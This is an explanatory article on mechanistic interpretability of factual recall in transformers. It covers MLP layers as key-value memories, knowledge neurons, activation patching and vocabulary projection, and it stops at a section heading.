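# How transformer MLP layers store and retrieve factual associations

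## Facts as triples and the parts of a transformer that handle them

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, and doing this well requires a lot of knowledge about the world. For example, GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI released in 2019, should continue the words "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". It learned this association in training, which adjusted its weights to make such predictions more accurate. Research on factual recall tries to find out which weights store an association and how the model uses them to answer a prompt. Most of this research studies the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, and much of it focuses on one component, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer.

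Facts have no natural unit, so researchers have had to choose one. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). A prompt states the subject and relation in ordinary words and stops just before the object. The experimenter then measures the probability the model assigns to the object as the next word. Several prompts can express the same triple, and "The Space Needle is located in the city of" is one of them for this example. The literature calls any property of the subject an attribute, so the Space Needle's attributes also include being a tower, having an observation deck and dating from 1962. The object is the attribute that completes the prompt.

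In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), Geva, Bastings and colleagues use only prompts that the model already completes correctly, about 1,200 for each of two models. They count the first fragment of an answer as the answer, so "Wash" can stand for "Washington". This narrow format makes for clean experiments, but it leaves out facts that need a date or a condition, and every case in which the model gets the fact wrong.

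### From the prompt to the answer

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 entries for GPT-2 XL). Names often split into several tokens. Geva and colleagues mention the sprinter Pietro Mennea, whose name becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men", "nea". Suppose "Space Needle" becomes "Space", "Need" and "le". The prompt then has seven tokens, ending in "downtown".

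A learned table, the embedding matrix, supplies a vector for each token, and GPT-2 adds a second vector that encodes the token's place in the sequence. From here on the model carries seven vectors, one per position, through a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL has 48 of these; GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that turns up in many of the same experiments, has 28. Every layer updates every vector by the same rule:

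new state = old state + attention output + MLP output

In symbols, for position *i* and layer *ℓ*:

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

In this equation, each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* and treat it as a channel through which all the layers communicate. At any depth, it equals the original embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added. What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer adds its negative.

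After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by an output matrix, or unembedding matrix, to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Since the stream is a sum and the multiplication is linear, the score for "Seattle" is also a sum, with one term for each component that wrote to the final position. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers use this to measure a component's direct contribution to a prediction. Layer normalization, which rescales the stream before each component reads it, complicates the arithmetic, but for a fixed input one can treat the scale as a constant. An MLP layer that writes something about Seattle into the stream at "le" has no direct effect on the scores at "downtown", because it wrote to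 a different vector. It can affect those scores only if later layers carry the information to "downtown".

Attention is what makes it travel. An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. For position *i*, a head computes a weight for each position *j* up to and including *i*, passes the vectors at those positions through a learned matrix, and adds the weighted sum to the stream at *i*:

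$$a_i^{\ell} = \sum_{h}\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^{\ell,h}\, x_j^{\ell-1} W_{OV}^{\ell,h}$$

The weights *A* fix where the head reads from, and the matrix *W* fixes what it copies. The MLP layer does something quite different. It takes the vector at one position, multiplies it by a matrix that expands it, applies a nonlinear function σ to each entry, and multiplies it back down to size:

$$m_i^{\ell} = \sigma\big((x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell})\,W_{in}^{\ell}\big)\,W_{out}^{\ell}$$

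GPT-J runs attention and the MLP in parallel, so its MLP reads the state without the new attention output. The MLP's equation uses only the subscript *i*, whereas attention sums over *j*, so only attention moves information between positions. Elhage and colleagues describe a transformer with no layers, which can predict the next token only from the present one. Adding MLP layers without attention would not help it much. At "downtown", such a model could learn that city names tend to follow and which of them are common, but its prediction would be the same whether or not the prompt had mentioned the Space Needle.

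The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the usual division of labour, in which attention routes and combines information across positions, while MLP layers often transform features and retrieve factual knowledge. This is a fair first approximation, but Geva and colleagues also found attention heads whose weights map subjects to attributes, so the division is not strict.

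### The last token of the name and the last token of the prompt

Each position in these models can attend only to itself and earlier positions. At "Space", the model has only "The Space" to work with, which could continue as "Shuttle" or "Station". At "le", the last token of "The Space Needle", attention can bring together information from the whole name for the first time. Geva and colleagues therefore concentrate on the last subject token.

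The vectors at "le" can't depend on the words "is in downtown", because those words come later. The vectors would be exactly the same if the prompt had continued with "opened to the public in". So if the MLP layers fetch "Seattle" at this position, they do so without any information that a city is needed, and they presumably also fetch other attributes that this prompt doesn't need.

The model computes its prediction for the next token only from the final vector at the last position, "downtown". Attention must therefore move some information about the Space Needle from the name to that position. The architecture doesn't determine what that information is. Early heads could bring over the bare name, and MLP layers at "downtown" could then look up the city. Or the lookup could happen at "le", and later heads could bring over the result. Geva and colleagues note that the model might merge subject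 and relation at various layers and positions, and only experiments on trained models can show which of these it does.

### Neurons and superposition

Ferrando and colleagues reserve the word neuron for a single entry of the MLP's expanded vector after the nonlinear function. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Its output is a sum over them,

$$m_i^{\ell} = \sum_u n_u\, w_{out,u}$$

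where *n* is the activation of neuron *u* (its key vector, the input weights, determines how strongly it responds) and *w* is its value vector, the output weights that it adds to the stream in proportion. A neuron devoted to the Space Needle would be strongly active at "le" in this prompt and would push the stream towards "Seattle".

Single neurons are a natural place to look because the nonlinear function treats each of them separately. Single coordinates of the residual stream are not special in this way, because rotating the entire stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Newer architectures complicate the definition of a neuron a little. Llama 3 uses a gated MLP, in which a neuron's activation is the product of two values computed separately from the stream, and DeepSeek-V3 divides many of its MLP layers into "experts",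 of which only a few run on any given token. The layer equation holds for both, but a finding about neurons in GPT-2 XL does not automatically apply to them.

There may be far more facts than neurons, so a model may not be able to give each fact its own neuron. Superposition is the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly perpendicular and overlap slightly. "Located in Seattle" might then be a direction in the residual stream that shares all its coordinates with hundreds of unrelated features, and a neuron that responds to the Space Needle might also respond to a jazz trumpeter and a tax form. Interpretability researchers often see neurons with such mixed responses. Barez and colleagues warn against taking this as proof of superposition, because Lecomte and colleagues (2024) showed that mixed responses can arise even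 when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis, though most of the field works as if it were true.

### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation tests whether a component matters by setting its output to zero, or to its average over many texts, and measuring how the prediction changes. For example, one can ablate a block of MLP layers at the token "le" and measure how far the probability of "Seattle" falls. But the activation at "le" may carry several kinds of information, such as that the text is English or that the subject is a landmark, and ablation destroys all of it. The probability of "Seattle" can therefore fall for reasons unrelated to the Space Needle.

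Activation patching replaces an activation instead of deleting it. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such methods for non-experts, describes three runs of the model. The first run processes "The Space Needle is in downtown", and its internal activations are saved. The second processes "The Willis Tower is in downtown", for which the answer is "Chicago". The third repeats the Willis Tower prompt but overwrites one activation, such as the output of one MLP layer at the last token of the name, with the value saved from the first run. If the answer moves towards "Seattle", that activation carried enough information to shift it.

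Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the choice of the second prompt determines what the experiment can find. The Space Needle and the Willis Tower are both American landmarks, and both prompts are English sentences about a downtown, so patching between them finds the components that handle the landmark's identity. A component that only registers "the answer is a city" has the same activation in both runs, so patching doesn't reveal it. To find the components that handle the relation, one would keep the Space Needle in both prompts and change the question.

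Copying a Space Needle activation into the Willis Tower run tests whether it is sufficient for "Seattle", while copying a Willis Tower activation into the Space Needle run tests whether the original was necessary. The two tests can disagree. If two MLP layers both write "Seattle" at "le", each strongly enough to settle the answer, then either one suffices and neither is necessary. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for an idealized model, that with any number of parallel carriers from two up, every single patch can flip the answer while no single ablation does. In real networks, an ablation can similarly make an important component look minor, because later components sometimes compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which this backup made up about 70% of the loss.

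An activation saved from layer 20 of the Space Needle run already reflects the computation of the 19 layers below it. If patching it in produces "Seattle", then information that singles out Seattle was present by layer 20, but it may have entered the residual stream much earlier.

### Where a fact is stored, how it is retrieved, where it can be changed

Patching works on activations, which exist only while the model runs. The model retains the fact between runs, so the fact must be stored in the weights. Going from a finding about activations to a claim about weights conflates three questions.

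The fact about the Space Needle is stored in whichever weights hold what the model learned about it in training. Explaining how the model retrieves the fact means finding the layers and positions at which the city enters the residual stream during a run, and the route it takes to "downtown". The fact can be edited at any weights that could be changed to make the model answer "Paris" instead.

The layer where an edit changes a fact need not be the layer that stores it. Suppose that the MLP at layer 10 supplies "Seattle" at the last token of "Space Needle". An editor could leave layer 10 alone and alter layer 20 so that, when the subject is the Space Needle, it subtracts the Seattle direction and adds the Paris direction. Because the residual stream is a sum of layer outputs, the model would now answer "Paris", even though layer 10 would still hold the old association. The edit's success would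 therefore be poor evidence that layer 20 had stored the fact.

Meng and colleagues connect all three questions. They used a form of patching (causal tracing) to find where activations matter, inferred that MLP layers in the middle of the network store the association, and tested the inference by editing the weights of one such layer. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. Geva and colleagues studied only retrieval, and they point out that their experiments, which block attention between chosen positions, show where information propagates and not where it is located. Hase and colleagues directly challenged the link from tracing to editing. Kowshik and Feucht (2024) summarise the result in *Factual Association*, a set of course notes from David Bau's laboratory, saying that causal tracing gave no insight into which MLP layer would be best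 to edit.

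## The MLP layer as a key-value memory

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, rewrote the MLP layer's computation as a lookup in a memory. Leaving out bias terms, they express the layer, which they call a feed-forward layer, as

$$FF(x) = f(xK^{\top})\,V$$

Here *x* is the vector that the layer reads at one token position. The rows of *K* are the neurons' key vectors, and the rows of *V* are their value vectors. The product of *x* and the transposed *K* is a list of dot products, one per key, and the function *f* acts on each of them separately. The output is the same sum over neurons as before, with each activation now written out as a match between the input and a key:

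$$FF(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

The name "memory" comes from the neural memory of Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2015), an older design with the same form except that it uses a softmax in place of *f*. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2022) notes that the transformer's inventors had already pointed out the resemblance in an appendix.

For example, if the input is *x* = (1, 2) and three neurons have keys (1, 0), (0, −1) and (1, 1), the dot products are 1, −2 and 3. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the coefficients are 1, 0 and 3. If the value vectors are (2, 0), (5, 5) and (0, 1), the layer outputs 1·(2, 0) + 0·(5, 5) + 3·(0, 1) = (2, 3). A softmax memory would instead turn the dot products into weights of about 0.118, 0.006 and 0.876, which sum to one, and would output roughly (0.27, 0.91).

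Because softmax weights sum to 1, a strong match with one key lowers the weights of the others. Suppose we add a fourth neuron whose key, (2, 1), has a dot product of 4 with the input. The third neuron's weight in the softmax memory falls from 0.876 to about 0.26, while its coefficient in the MLP stays at 3. An MLP layer could therefore add several attributes of the Space Needle at the last token of its name without any of them weakening the others.

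The match between input and key is also loose. The input (0, 5) points less closely along the key (1, 1) than (1, 2) does, but it produces a coefficient of 5 instead of 3, because a dot product grows with the length of the input. Layer normalization limits this effect, but inputs that only partly match a key can still activate its neuron. The survey *The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports Zhong and colleagues' (2025) argument that such imprecise retrieval encourages a layer to store several unrelated facts under the same key, as one would expect under superposition.

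Interpretability work still starts from this equation, as *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) does, but the gated MLPs in models such as Llama 3 need a modified version. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) describes a neuron with two reading vectors and one output vector. Its coefficient is

$$\mathrm{Swish}(x \cdot w_{gate})\,(x \cdot w_{in})$$

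where Swish is a smooth relative of ReLU. With the input (1, 2), a gate vector (1, 1) and an input vector (0, −1), the coefficient is about 2.86 × (−2) = −5.7, so the neuron subtracts its value vector. No single vector is the key of such a neuron, and a strong activation can push the stream in either of two opposite directions.

The equation holds for any MLP, including one with random weights, so it is not evidence that the layer acts as a memory. Such evidence has to come from examining the keys and values of a trained model.

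### What the keys respond to

Geva, Schuster and colleagues studied a 16-layer language model trained on WikiText-103, which contains over 100 million tokens from Wikipedia. They sampled ten of the 4,096 keys in each layer, 160 in all. For each key, they ran the model on every prefix of every training sentence and collected the 25 prefixes that activated the key most. Graduate students then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25. They labelled each pattern "shallow", such as a recurring word or phrase, or "semantic", such as a shared topic.

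The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. Shallow patterns dominate in layers 1 to 9, where the prefixes often share their last word, and semantic patterns are more common in layers 10 to 16. One neuron in layer 1 responds to text that ends in "substitutes", and one in layer 16 responds to text about television shows. For one neuron in layer 5, 21 of the 25 prefixes end in "press", though their subjects vary and include video game players pressing a button, journalists and a wrestling move. A second test, on 1,600 keys, removed one token from each top prefix and measured the change in activation. Removing the last token changed the activation less in the upper layers, which supports the division into shallow and semantic layers.

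They also measured how neurons work together, using 4,000 prefixes from the validation set. A typical prefix activated 10% to 50% of a layer's neurons (roughly 400 to 2,000). They projected the layer's output and each neuron's value vector onto the vocabulary and compared the top tokens. In every layer, the layer's top token differed from every neuron's for at least about 68% of prefixes. When a neuron did match the layer, the token was a common word such as "the" or "of" in 60% of cases, and the prefix had fewer than five tokens in 43%. They suggest that single neurons may "cache" very common patterns, while other predictions need many neurons.

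Adding an MLP layer's output to the residual stream usually leaves the stream's top prediction unchanged. When the prediction does change, it rarely becomes the layer's top token and is more often a third token that was top in neither. Geva, Schuster and colleagues conjecture that the layer can act as a veto, lowering the score of the stream's top token so that another token ranks first.

Most of the patterns were word sequences and topics, so little of this concerns facts directly. The published example closest to a relation is a neuron in layer 10 that responds to statements that something is part of a group, such as a man in the Indian delegation or *Toy Story* in a list of films. It responds whatever the subject is, so it can't by itself supply the object of a triple. The study also didn't switch off any neurons to see which predictions would get worse. Still, a shallow pattern can be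 what factual recall needs. A neuron that fired whenever the text ended in "Space Needle" would count as shallow, and its value vector could still add "Seattle" to the stream.

It is also unclear how much a pattern among the top examples reveals about a neuron. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected the sentences that most activated individual coordinates of BERT. For coordinate 221, the top sentences from a set of Quora questions were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia began with dates, and those from novels described characters pulling things out of pockets and bags. Annotators found patterns for 80% of coordinates and 82% of random directions, compared with 14% of randomly drawn sets of sentences.

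These were coordinates of BERT's final output, so the percentages may not carry over to MLP neurons. The WikiText model was also trained only on Wikipedia, which makes the choice of dataset less of a problem. But if at least a tenth of a layer's neurons fire on a typical token, the average neuron fires on roughly ten million tokens of the training set, and its top 25 examples may not represent the rest.

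Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, repeated the exercise on newer models. One annotator looked at the ten top texts for each of 50 neurons in a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model from 2024. The annotator saw no clear pattern in 36 neurons, a surface pattern in 6 and a higher-level concept in 8. This standard is stricter than a pattern in three prefixes out of 25, and the results are much less tidy. Ye and colleagues also had a language model describe each neuron and then use the description to predict when the neuron would fire. The neurons scored 0.71, where 1 is perfect, but neurons in a network with random weights scored 0.68. Sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break activations into simpler features, scored only slightly higher, at 0.78.

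### Training inputs as keys

Irie and colleagues describe a different memory, whose keys are the inputs that a layer saw in training. Consider a linear layer *y* = *Wx*, with *x* now a column vector. When gradient descent processes a training input, it changes *W* by the outer product of an error signal *e* and that input. The error signal is the negative gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, times the learning rate, so it points in the direction in which the output should have moved. After *T* training inputs the weights are

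$$W = W_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t\, x_t^{\top}$$

where the first term is the initial matrix. Applying this matrix to a new input gives

$$Wx = W_0 x + \sum_{t=1}^{T} (x_t \cdot x)\, e_t$$

Each past input acts as a key, its error signal is the value, and the dot product with the new input sets the weight. The layer's output is attention over all its training inputs, without the softmax. Irie and colleagues call this the dual form and trace it to work by Aizerman and colleagues in 1964. The dual form is exact for plain gradient descent. Large language models usually train with optimizers such as Adam, which rescales the update to each weight separately, so the dual form is not exact for them.

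In this view the number of keys grows with the training run, whereas the key-value reading of the MLP has a fixed set, one per neuron. The two fit together, because an MLP contains two linear layers. The input to the second is the list of neuron activations, so the dual form gives the value vector of neuron *i* as

$$v_i = v_{i,0} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} n_{i,t}\, e_t$$

where *n* is the neuron's activation on training input *t*. Suppose a training passage mentions the Space Needle and continues with "Seattle". Gradient descent then adds a correction to the value vector of every active neuron, in proportion to its activation. If hundreds of neurons per layer are active, each layer spreads the correction over hundreds of value vectors, and later passages add their own corrections on top. The training rule alone gives no reason to expect one neuron per fact.

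Irie and colleagues tested the dual form on small networks because it requires recording every input to every layer during training. One network learned to recognise handwritten digits from 384,000 training presentations. For each test image, they added up the attention weights on training images of each digit. When the network was right, the digit with the largest total in the last layer matched its answer 84.7% of the time. When the network was wrong, that digit matched its answer 60.1% of the time and the true digit only 20.6% of the time.

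They then trained a network on digits first and on pictures of clothing afterwards, and its accuracy on digits fell from 97% to 45%. In the dual form, the sum still contains all the digit examples, but the clothing examples now interfere. In one case the network read a clear "1" as a "3", and the training images that received the most attention in its last layer were dresses, which had the same label as the digit 3. Similarly, a fact's contribution can remain in a language model's weights even when the model can't retrieve the fact.

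A small recurrent language model behaved similarly. For a test sentence about a warship, the training passages with the highest weights came from articles about other warships and had similar sentence structure. But the method can't be applied to a model that has already been trained. It also shows only which training inputs a layer combines, not how their error signals add up to an answer. The same algebra applies to every linear layer, including those inside attention heads, so it gives no reason to favor MLP layers as the place where facts are stored. Jia and colleagues still list storage in MLP layers and storage in attention as competing hypotheses.

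### Knowledge neurons

The dual form leaves open whether a few neurons matter far more than the rest for a particular fact. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, searched for such neurons in BERT-base-cased, which has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each. BERT fills in a masked word using the text on both sides. For example, it should complete "The capital of Ireland is ___" with "Dublin". Dai and colleagues examined neurons only at the position of the blank, so their method would miss a neuron that retrieves the city at the position of "Ireland".

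They score each neuron by how much it contributes to the probability of the correct answer. Let *P(w)* be this probability when the experimenter sets the neuron's activation to *w* and leaves the rest of the network alone, and let *w̄* be the activation that the neuron actually has. The attribution score is

$$\mathrm{Attr} = \bar{w}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w})}{\partial w}\, d\alpha$$

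This method, called integrated gradients, raises the activation from zero to its actual value and adds up the effect of each small increase. Dai and colleagues approximate the integral with 20 steps. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the exact integral equals *P(w̄)* − *P(0)*, the probability the answer would lose if the neuron were switched off. A high score means the prediction depends on the neuron's activation.

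Some high-scoring neurons may respond to a prompt's wording or grammar. To remove them, Dai and colleagues express each fact in several ways, using a dataset with 27,738 facts and an average of 8.63 prompt templates for each of 34 relations. For each prompt, they keep the neurons that score at least a fifth as high as the top neuron. They then keep only the neurons shared by enough of a fact's prompts, starting with a threshold of 70% and adjusting it for each relation until facts have an average of two to five neurons. They call the remaining neurons knowledge neurons.

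The method finds an average of 4.13 knowledge neurons per fact, most of them in the top layers. The number is small partly because the threshold is set to make it so. Comparison with a baseline, which picks about as many neurons using their activations but not gradients, is more informative. Setting the activations of the knowledge neurons to zero reduced the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% on average, compared with 1.47% for the baseline neurons. Doubling the activations raised the probability by 31.17% for knowledge neurons and lowered it by 1.27% for the baseline. So a handful of BERT's 36,864 neurons has a large effect on a given answer, although most of the answer's probability remains when they are set to zero. Activation alone is a poor guide to which neurons these are.

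Dai and colleagues also collected new sentences from the web. A fact's knowledge neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on texts that mentioned both subject and object, with the object masked, and 0.019 on texts that mentioned the subject, with a random word masked. *One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024) adapts the method to large language models and to facts in several languages.

### Firing for a fact and storing it

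A neuron fires for a fact if its activation is high on prompts that express the fact. It stores the fact, or part of it, if its weights supply the association, meaning that its key responds to the subject, perhaps together with the relation, and its value vector moves the prediction towards the object. The suppression experiment shows that the answer depends on the neuron's activity, which is more than showing that the neuron fires, but an answer can depend on a neuron that doesn't store the fact.

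A neuron might respond to any question about a capital and raise the scores of all capital cities. Removing it would make "Dublin" less likely, but also "Paris" in a question about France, and other parts of the model would determine which capital it predicts. Some knowledge neurons seem to work this way. Two facts with the same relation share 1.23 knowledge neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for two facts with different relations. Dai and colleagues used this overlap to erase whole relations. They set to zero the value vectors of the 20 neurons that occurred most often among the facts of one relation. When they did this for places of birth, the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts the right words) rose by 106.6% on that relation and by 1.1% on others.

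A neuron near the top of the network could also respond to a stream that already points towards "Dublin" and push it further in the same direction. Its weights would then amplify an answer that lower layers had found. This is a real possibility because most knowledge neurons sit in BERT's top layers, at the position where it makes the prediction. Doubling such a neuron's activation would raise the answer's probability, as the experiment found.

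In a third experiment, Dai and colleagues tried to change facts by subtracting the old answer's embedding from the value vectors of about four knowledge neurons and adding the new answer's embedding, multiplied by eight. The model's prediction changed in 48.5% of cases, and the new answer came first in 34.4%. Editing the same number of random neurons gave 4.7% and 0%. In *Knowledge neurons in pretrained transformers*, a LessWrong discussion of an early version of the work, a commenter argued that writing an answer's embedding into any active neuron should make that answer more likely. Random neurons are a weak control for this effect because many of them may be barely active on the prompt. A better control would make the same edit to neurons that are as active as the knowledge neurons but have low attribution scores.

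## Reading value vectors as words

When Dai and colleagues tried to change facts in BERT, they added the new answer's embedding to a few value vectors. This makes sense only if value vectors and word embeddings share a space, so that a direction in that space can stand for a word. If they do, one can also read off which words an existing value vector favors, a method called vocabulary projection.

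Let *U* be the model's output matrix, with one column per token, and let *v* be a value vector. The product *vU* gives every token a score, and the researcher looks at the highest-scoring tokens. The same operation applied to the residual stream at an intermediate layer is called the logit lens, after a 2020 post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist.

Suppose *v* = (2, −1) and the vocabulary has three tokens, whose columns in *U* are (1, 0) for "Seattle", (0.5, 0.5) for "coffee" and (−1, 1) for "Chicago". The scores are 2, 0.5 and −3. If the neuron fires with a coefficient of 3, they become 6, 1.5 and −9. Multiplying by a positive number never changes the order, but here it raises the softmax probability of "Seattle" from 81% to 99%. For this reason, Geva, Schuster and colleagues ignore the exact probabilities and mostly use the ranking.

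A neuron's effect on the prediction also depends on what the stream already favors. If *p(w)* is the probability of token *w* before the neuron's contribution, *m* is the neuron's activation and *s* is a token's score, then, leaving out layer normalization, the new probability is

$$p'(w) = \frac{p(w)\, e^{m s_w}}{\sum_u p(u)\, e^{m s_u}}$$

A positive score therefore doesn't guarantee that a token becomes more likely. If a neuron adds 2 to the score of "Seattle" and 3 to the score of every other token, "Seattle" becomes less likely.

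### When the coefficient is negative

A negative coefficient reverses the ranking. In the example, a coefficient of −0.1 gives scores of −0.2, −0.05 and 0.3, so the neuron now favors "Chicago". This can't happen in the WikiText model, because ReLU never outputs a negative number. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU whose minimum output is about −0.17, so a GPT-2 neuron can weakly promote the tokens at the bottom of its list. Even this weak effect may matter. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) reports that clamping only the negative inputs to the activation function in a small group of neurons harmed the models' grammar far more than doing the same to random neurons.

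In gated MLPs, the coefficient can be strongly negative. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* also points out that flipping the signs of both the input vector and the output vector leaves a gated neuron's behavior unchanged. But the flip swaps the two ends of the projected list. The choice of which end is the top is therefore arbitrary for a neuron in Llama or Gemma, and one can't tell which tokens the neuron promotes without also looking at its input vector.

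### Matching values to the next word

Geva, Schuster and colleagues first tested the projection on their 16-layer WikiText model. For every neuron, they took the training prefix that activated its key most and checked whether the next word in the text was the top token of the neuron's value vector. In layers 1 to 10, the two almost never matched. From layer 11, the agreement rate rose quickly to as much as 3.5%, or about 140 of a layer's 4,096 neurons. A token picked at random from the vocabulary would match 0.0004% of the time.

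The 0.0004% baseline is very easy to beat because the next word in a text is often a common one. A value vector that favored "the" would match far more often than that, whatever its key responded to. Pairing each value with another neuron's key would have been a fairer comparison.

They also took the 100 value vectors that put the most probability on a single token. Of these, 97 were in layers 11 to 16. For 46 of the 100, the top token was the word that followed at least one of the key's top 50 prefixes. A few matched much more often. For a neuron in layer 15 whose top token is "part", that word followed 92% of the top prefixes, including one that ends in "owing in large". For a neuron in layer 12 whose top token is "jail", the figure was 4%, or two of 50. Most of the published examples are stock phrases like "owing in large part", and none supplies an attribute of a named subject.

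### Labelling the top tokens

A value vector could be readable without predicting the next word. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) asked instead whether its top tokens have something in common. One can read each neuron's token scores separately because the MLP output is a weighted sum of value vectors and the projection onto the vocabulary is linear.

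Graduate students examined 280 value vectors, ten from each layer of the WikiText model and the 12-layer GPT-2. They looked at each vector's top 30 tokens and marked any pattern that at least four of the tokens shared, which took 8.5 minutes per vector on average. The top tokens of one GPT-2 vector include "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda", and those of another include "kg", "yards" and "pounds". The students did the same for whole MLP outputs and for random vectors with the same mean and standard deviation as the real value vectors. The table gives the share of top tokens that fitted a pattern, excluding patterns made up of function words or punctuation.

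| Vector | WikiText model | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Single value vectors | 55.1% | 36.7% |
| Random vectors | 22.7% | 16% |
| Whole MLP outputs | 19.7% | 11.8% |

The gap between real and random vectors is larger than it looks, because the only pattern the students found in the WikiText model's random vectors was names, which make up much of that model's vocabulary. In GPT-2, they assigned 24.9% of the real vectors' top tokens to a shared meaning, compared with 4% for random vectors. Almost two thirds of the top tokens in GPT-2 fitted no pattern. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues think the students missed some patterns, because the tokens come without context and recognizing a pattern like villages near European rivers requires some knowledge of geography.

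The patterns appeared in every layer, including the lower ones where the earlier test found almost no agreement. The two results are compatible because a neuron in layer 3 can favor words for drinks even if the next word is rarely one of them.

### Promotion, toxicity and early exit

The earlier work had conjectured that an MLP layer can veto the leading candidate. To test this, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues ran 2,000 validation examples through the WikiText model and a 24-layer GPT-2, and took the ten neurons in each layer that wrote the largest vectors. They compared cases where a layer moved the model's eventual answer into first place for good with cases where it pushed the leading token down the ranking. In GPT-2, the ten neurons gave a token taking the lead for good a mean score of 1.3, with an average maximum of 8.5 and an average minimum of −4.9. They gave a token losing the lead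 a mean score of 0.1, with an average maximum of 4.0 and an average minimum of −3.6. The leading token seems to fall mainly because the neurons promote other tokens more strongly.

"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space" concludes that MLP layers work by promoting tokens rather than eliminating them. But only differences between scores affect the probabilities, so raising every rival token's score by 2 has exactly the same effect as lowering the leading token's score by 2. The distinction is therefore about how the neurons change the scores, not necessarily about the resulting prediction.

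In the last few layers, by contrast, some neurons give the leading token strongly negative scores. Under 2% of value vectors produce most of the extreme scores. Some of these promote common words, while others, in the upper layers, promote very unlikely tokens, which does not change the top of the ranking.

In one test, Geva et al. (2022) searched the projections of GPT-2's value vectors for lists of harmless words such as "safe" and "thank". They picked ten vectors by hand, in under five minutes, and fixed their activations at 3. On 1,225 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. Choosing the ten vectors with an automatic toxicity score only lowered it to 52.7%. Two other methods, one that lowers the probability of undesired words and one that bans a list of words, reached 37.2% and 46.9%. With the hand-picked vectors, perplexity rose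 from 21.7 to 25.3, so the model became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. The drop in toxicity is causal evidence that the word lists are informative, but it doesn't show how much these neurons normally contribute, because they were held at 3 on every token and may rarely fire that strongly by themselves.

They also used the neurons to decide when the WikiText model could stop computing early. They grouped similar value vectors into clusters and stopped at a layer if its ten dominant neurons came from clusters that had been active when the model's prediction stopped changing on earlier examples. The rule skipped 20% of the layers, and the early answer matched the full model's in 94.1% of cases. Simple classifiers trained on the stream did about as well. The result supports the idea that dominant neurons signal a settled prediction, but it is little evidence about vocabulary projection,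 because the rule doesn't involve translating value vectors into words.

### Projecting every weight

Keys never enter the residual stream, so it is less obvious that one can project them. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, use a bit of linear algebra. Suppose *U′* is a matrix for which *UU′* is the identity. Then the match between an input and a key is

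$$x\,k^{\top} = (xU)\,(kU'^{\top})^{\top}$$

The left factor is the input expressed as token scores, so the right factor must measure how much each token counts towards activating the neuron. In practice, *U′* is replaced with the transpose of *U*, so a key is read as *kU*, the same operation as for values. The transpose isn't an exact inverse, but the exact one (the pseudo-inverse) gives a list whose top tokens don't represent the whole vector well. GPT-2 uses one matrix for both input embeddings and output, so the top tokens in *kU* are those whose own embeddings would activate the neuron most.

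In GPT-2 medium, which has 345 million parameters, some paired key and value vectors have similar word lists, such as lists about months or media. The key and value share at least 15 of their top 100 tokens in only about 5% of pairs. For attention heads, the projection produces pairs of input and output tokens, and some heads favor pairs related by geography or gender.

In their most informative experiment, Dar and colleagues fine-tuned the top three layers of a small GPT-2 to classify movie reviews and projected the weight changes onto the vocabulary. For the MLP keys and most of the attention weights, many of the changes read as words like "masterpiece" and "incompetence". The changes to the MLP value vectors and the attention output weights did not, which they call curious because these are the weights that write to the residual stream. A model can evidently learn something from new data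 without its value vectors changing in a readable way.

In two BERT models trained from different random starting points, each layer of one model correlated best with the same layer of the other after projection onto the vocabulary. Without projection, the matches looked random. The vocabulary therefore works to some extent as a shared coordinate system, but using it to pass activations from one model to another worked in only 3 of 11 attempts.

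### Early layers and indirect effects

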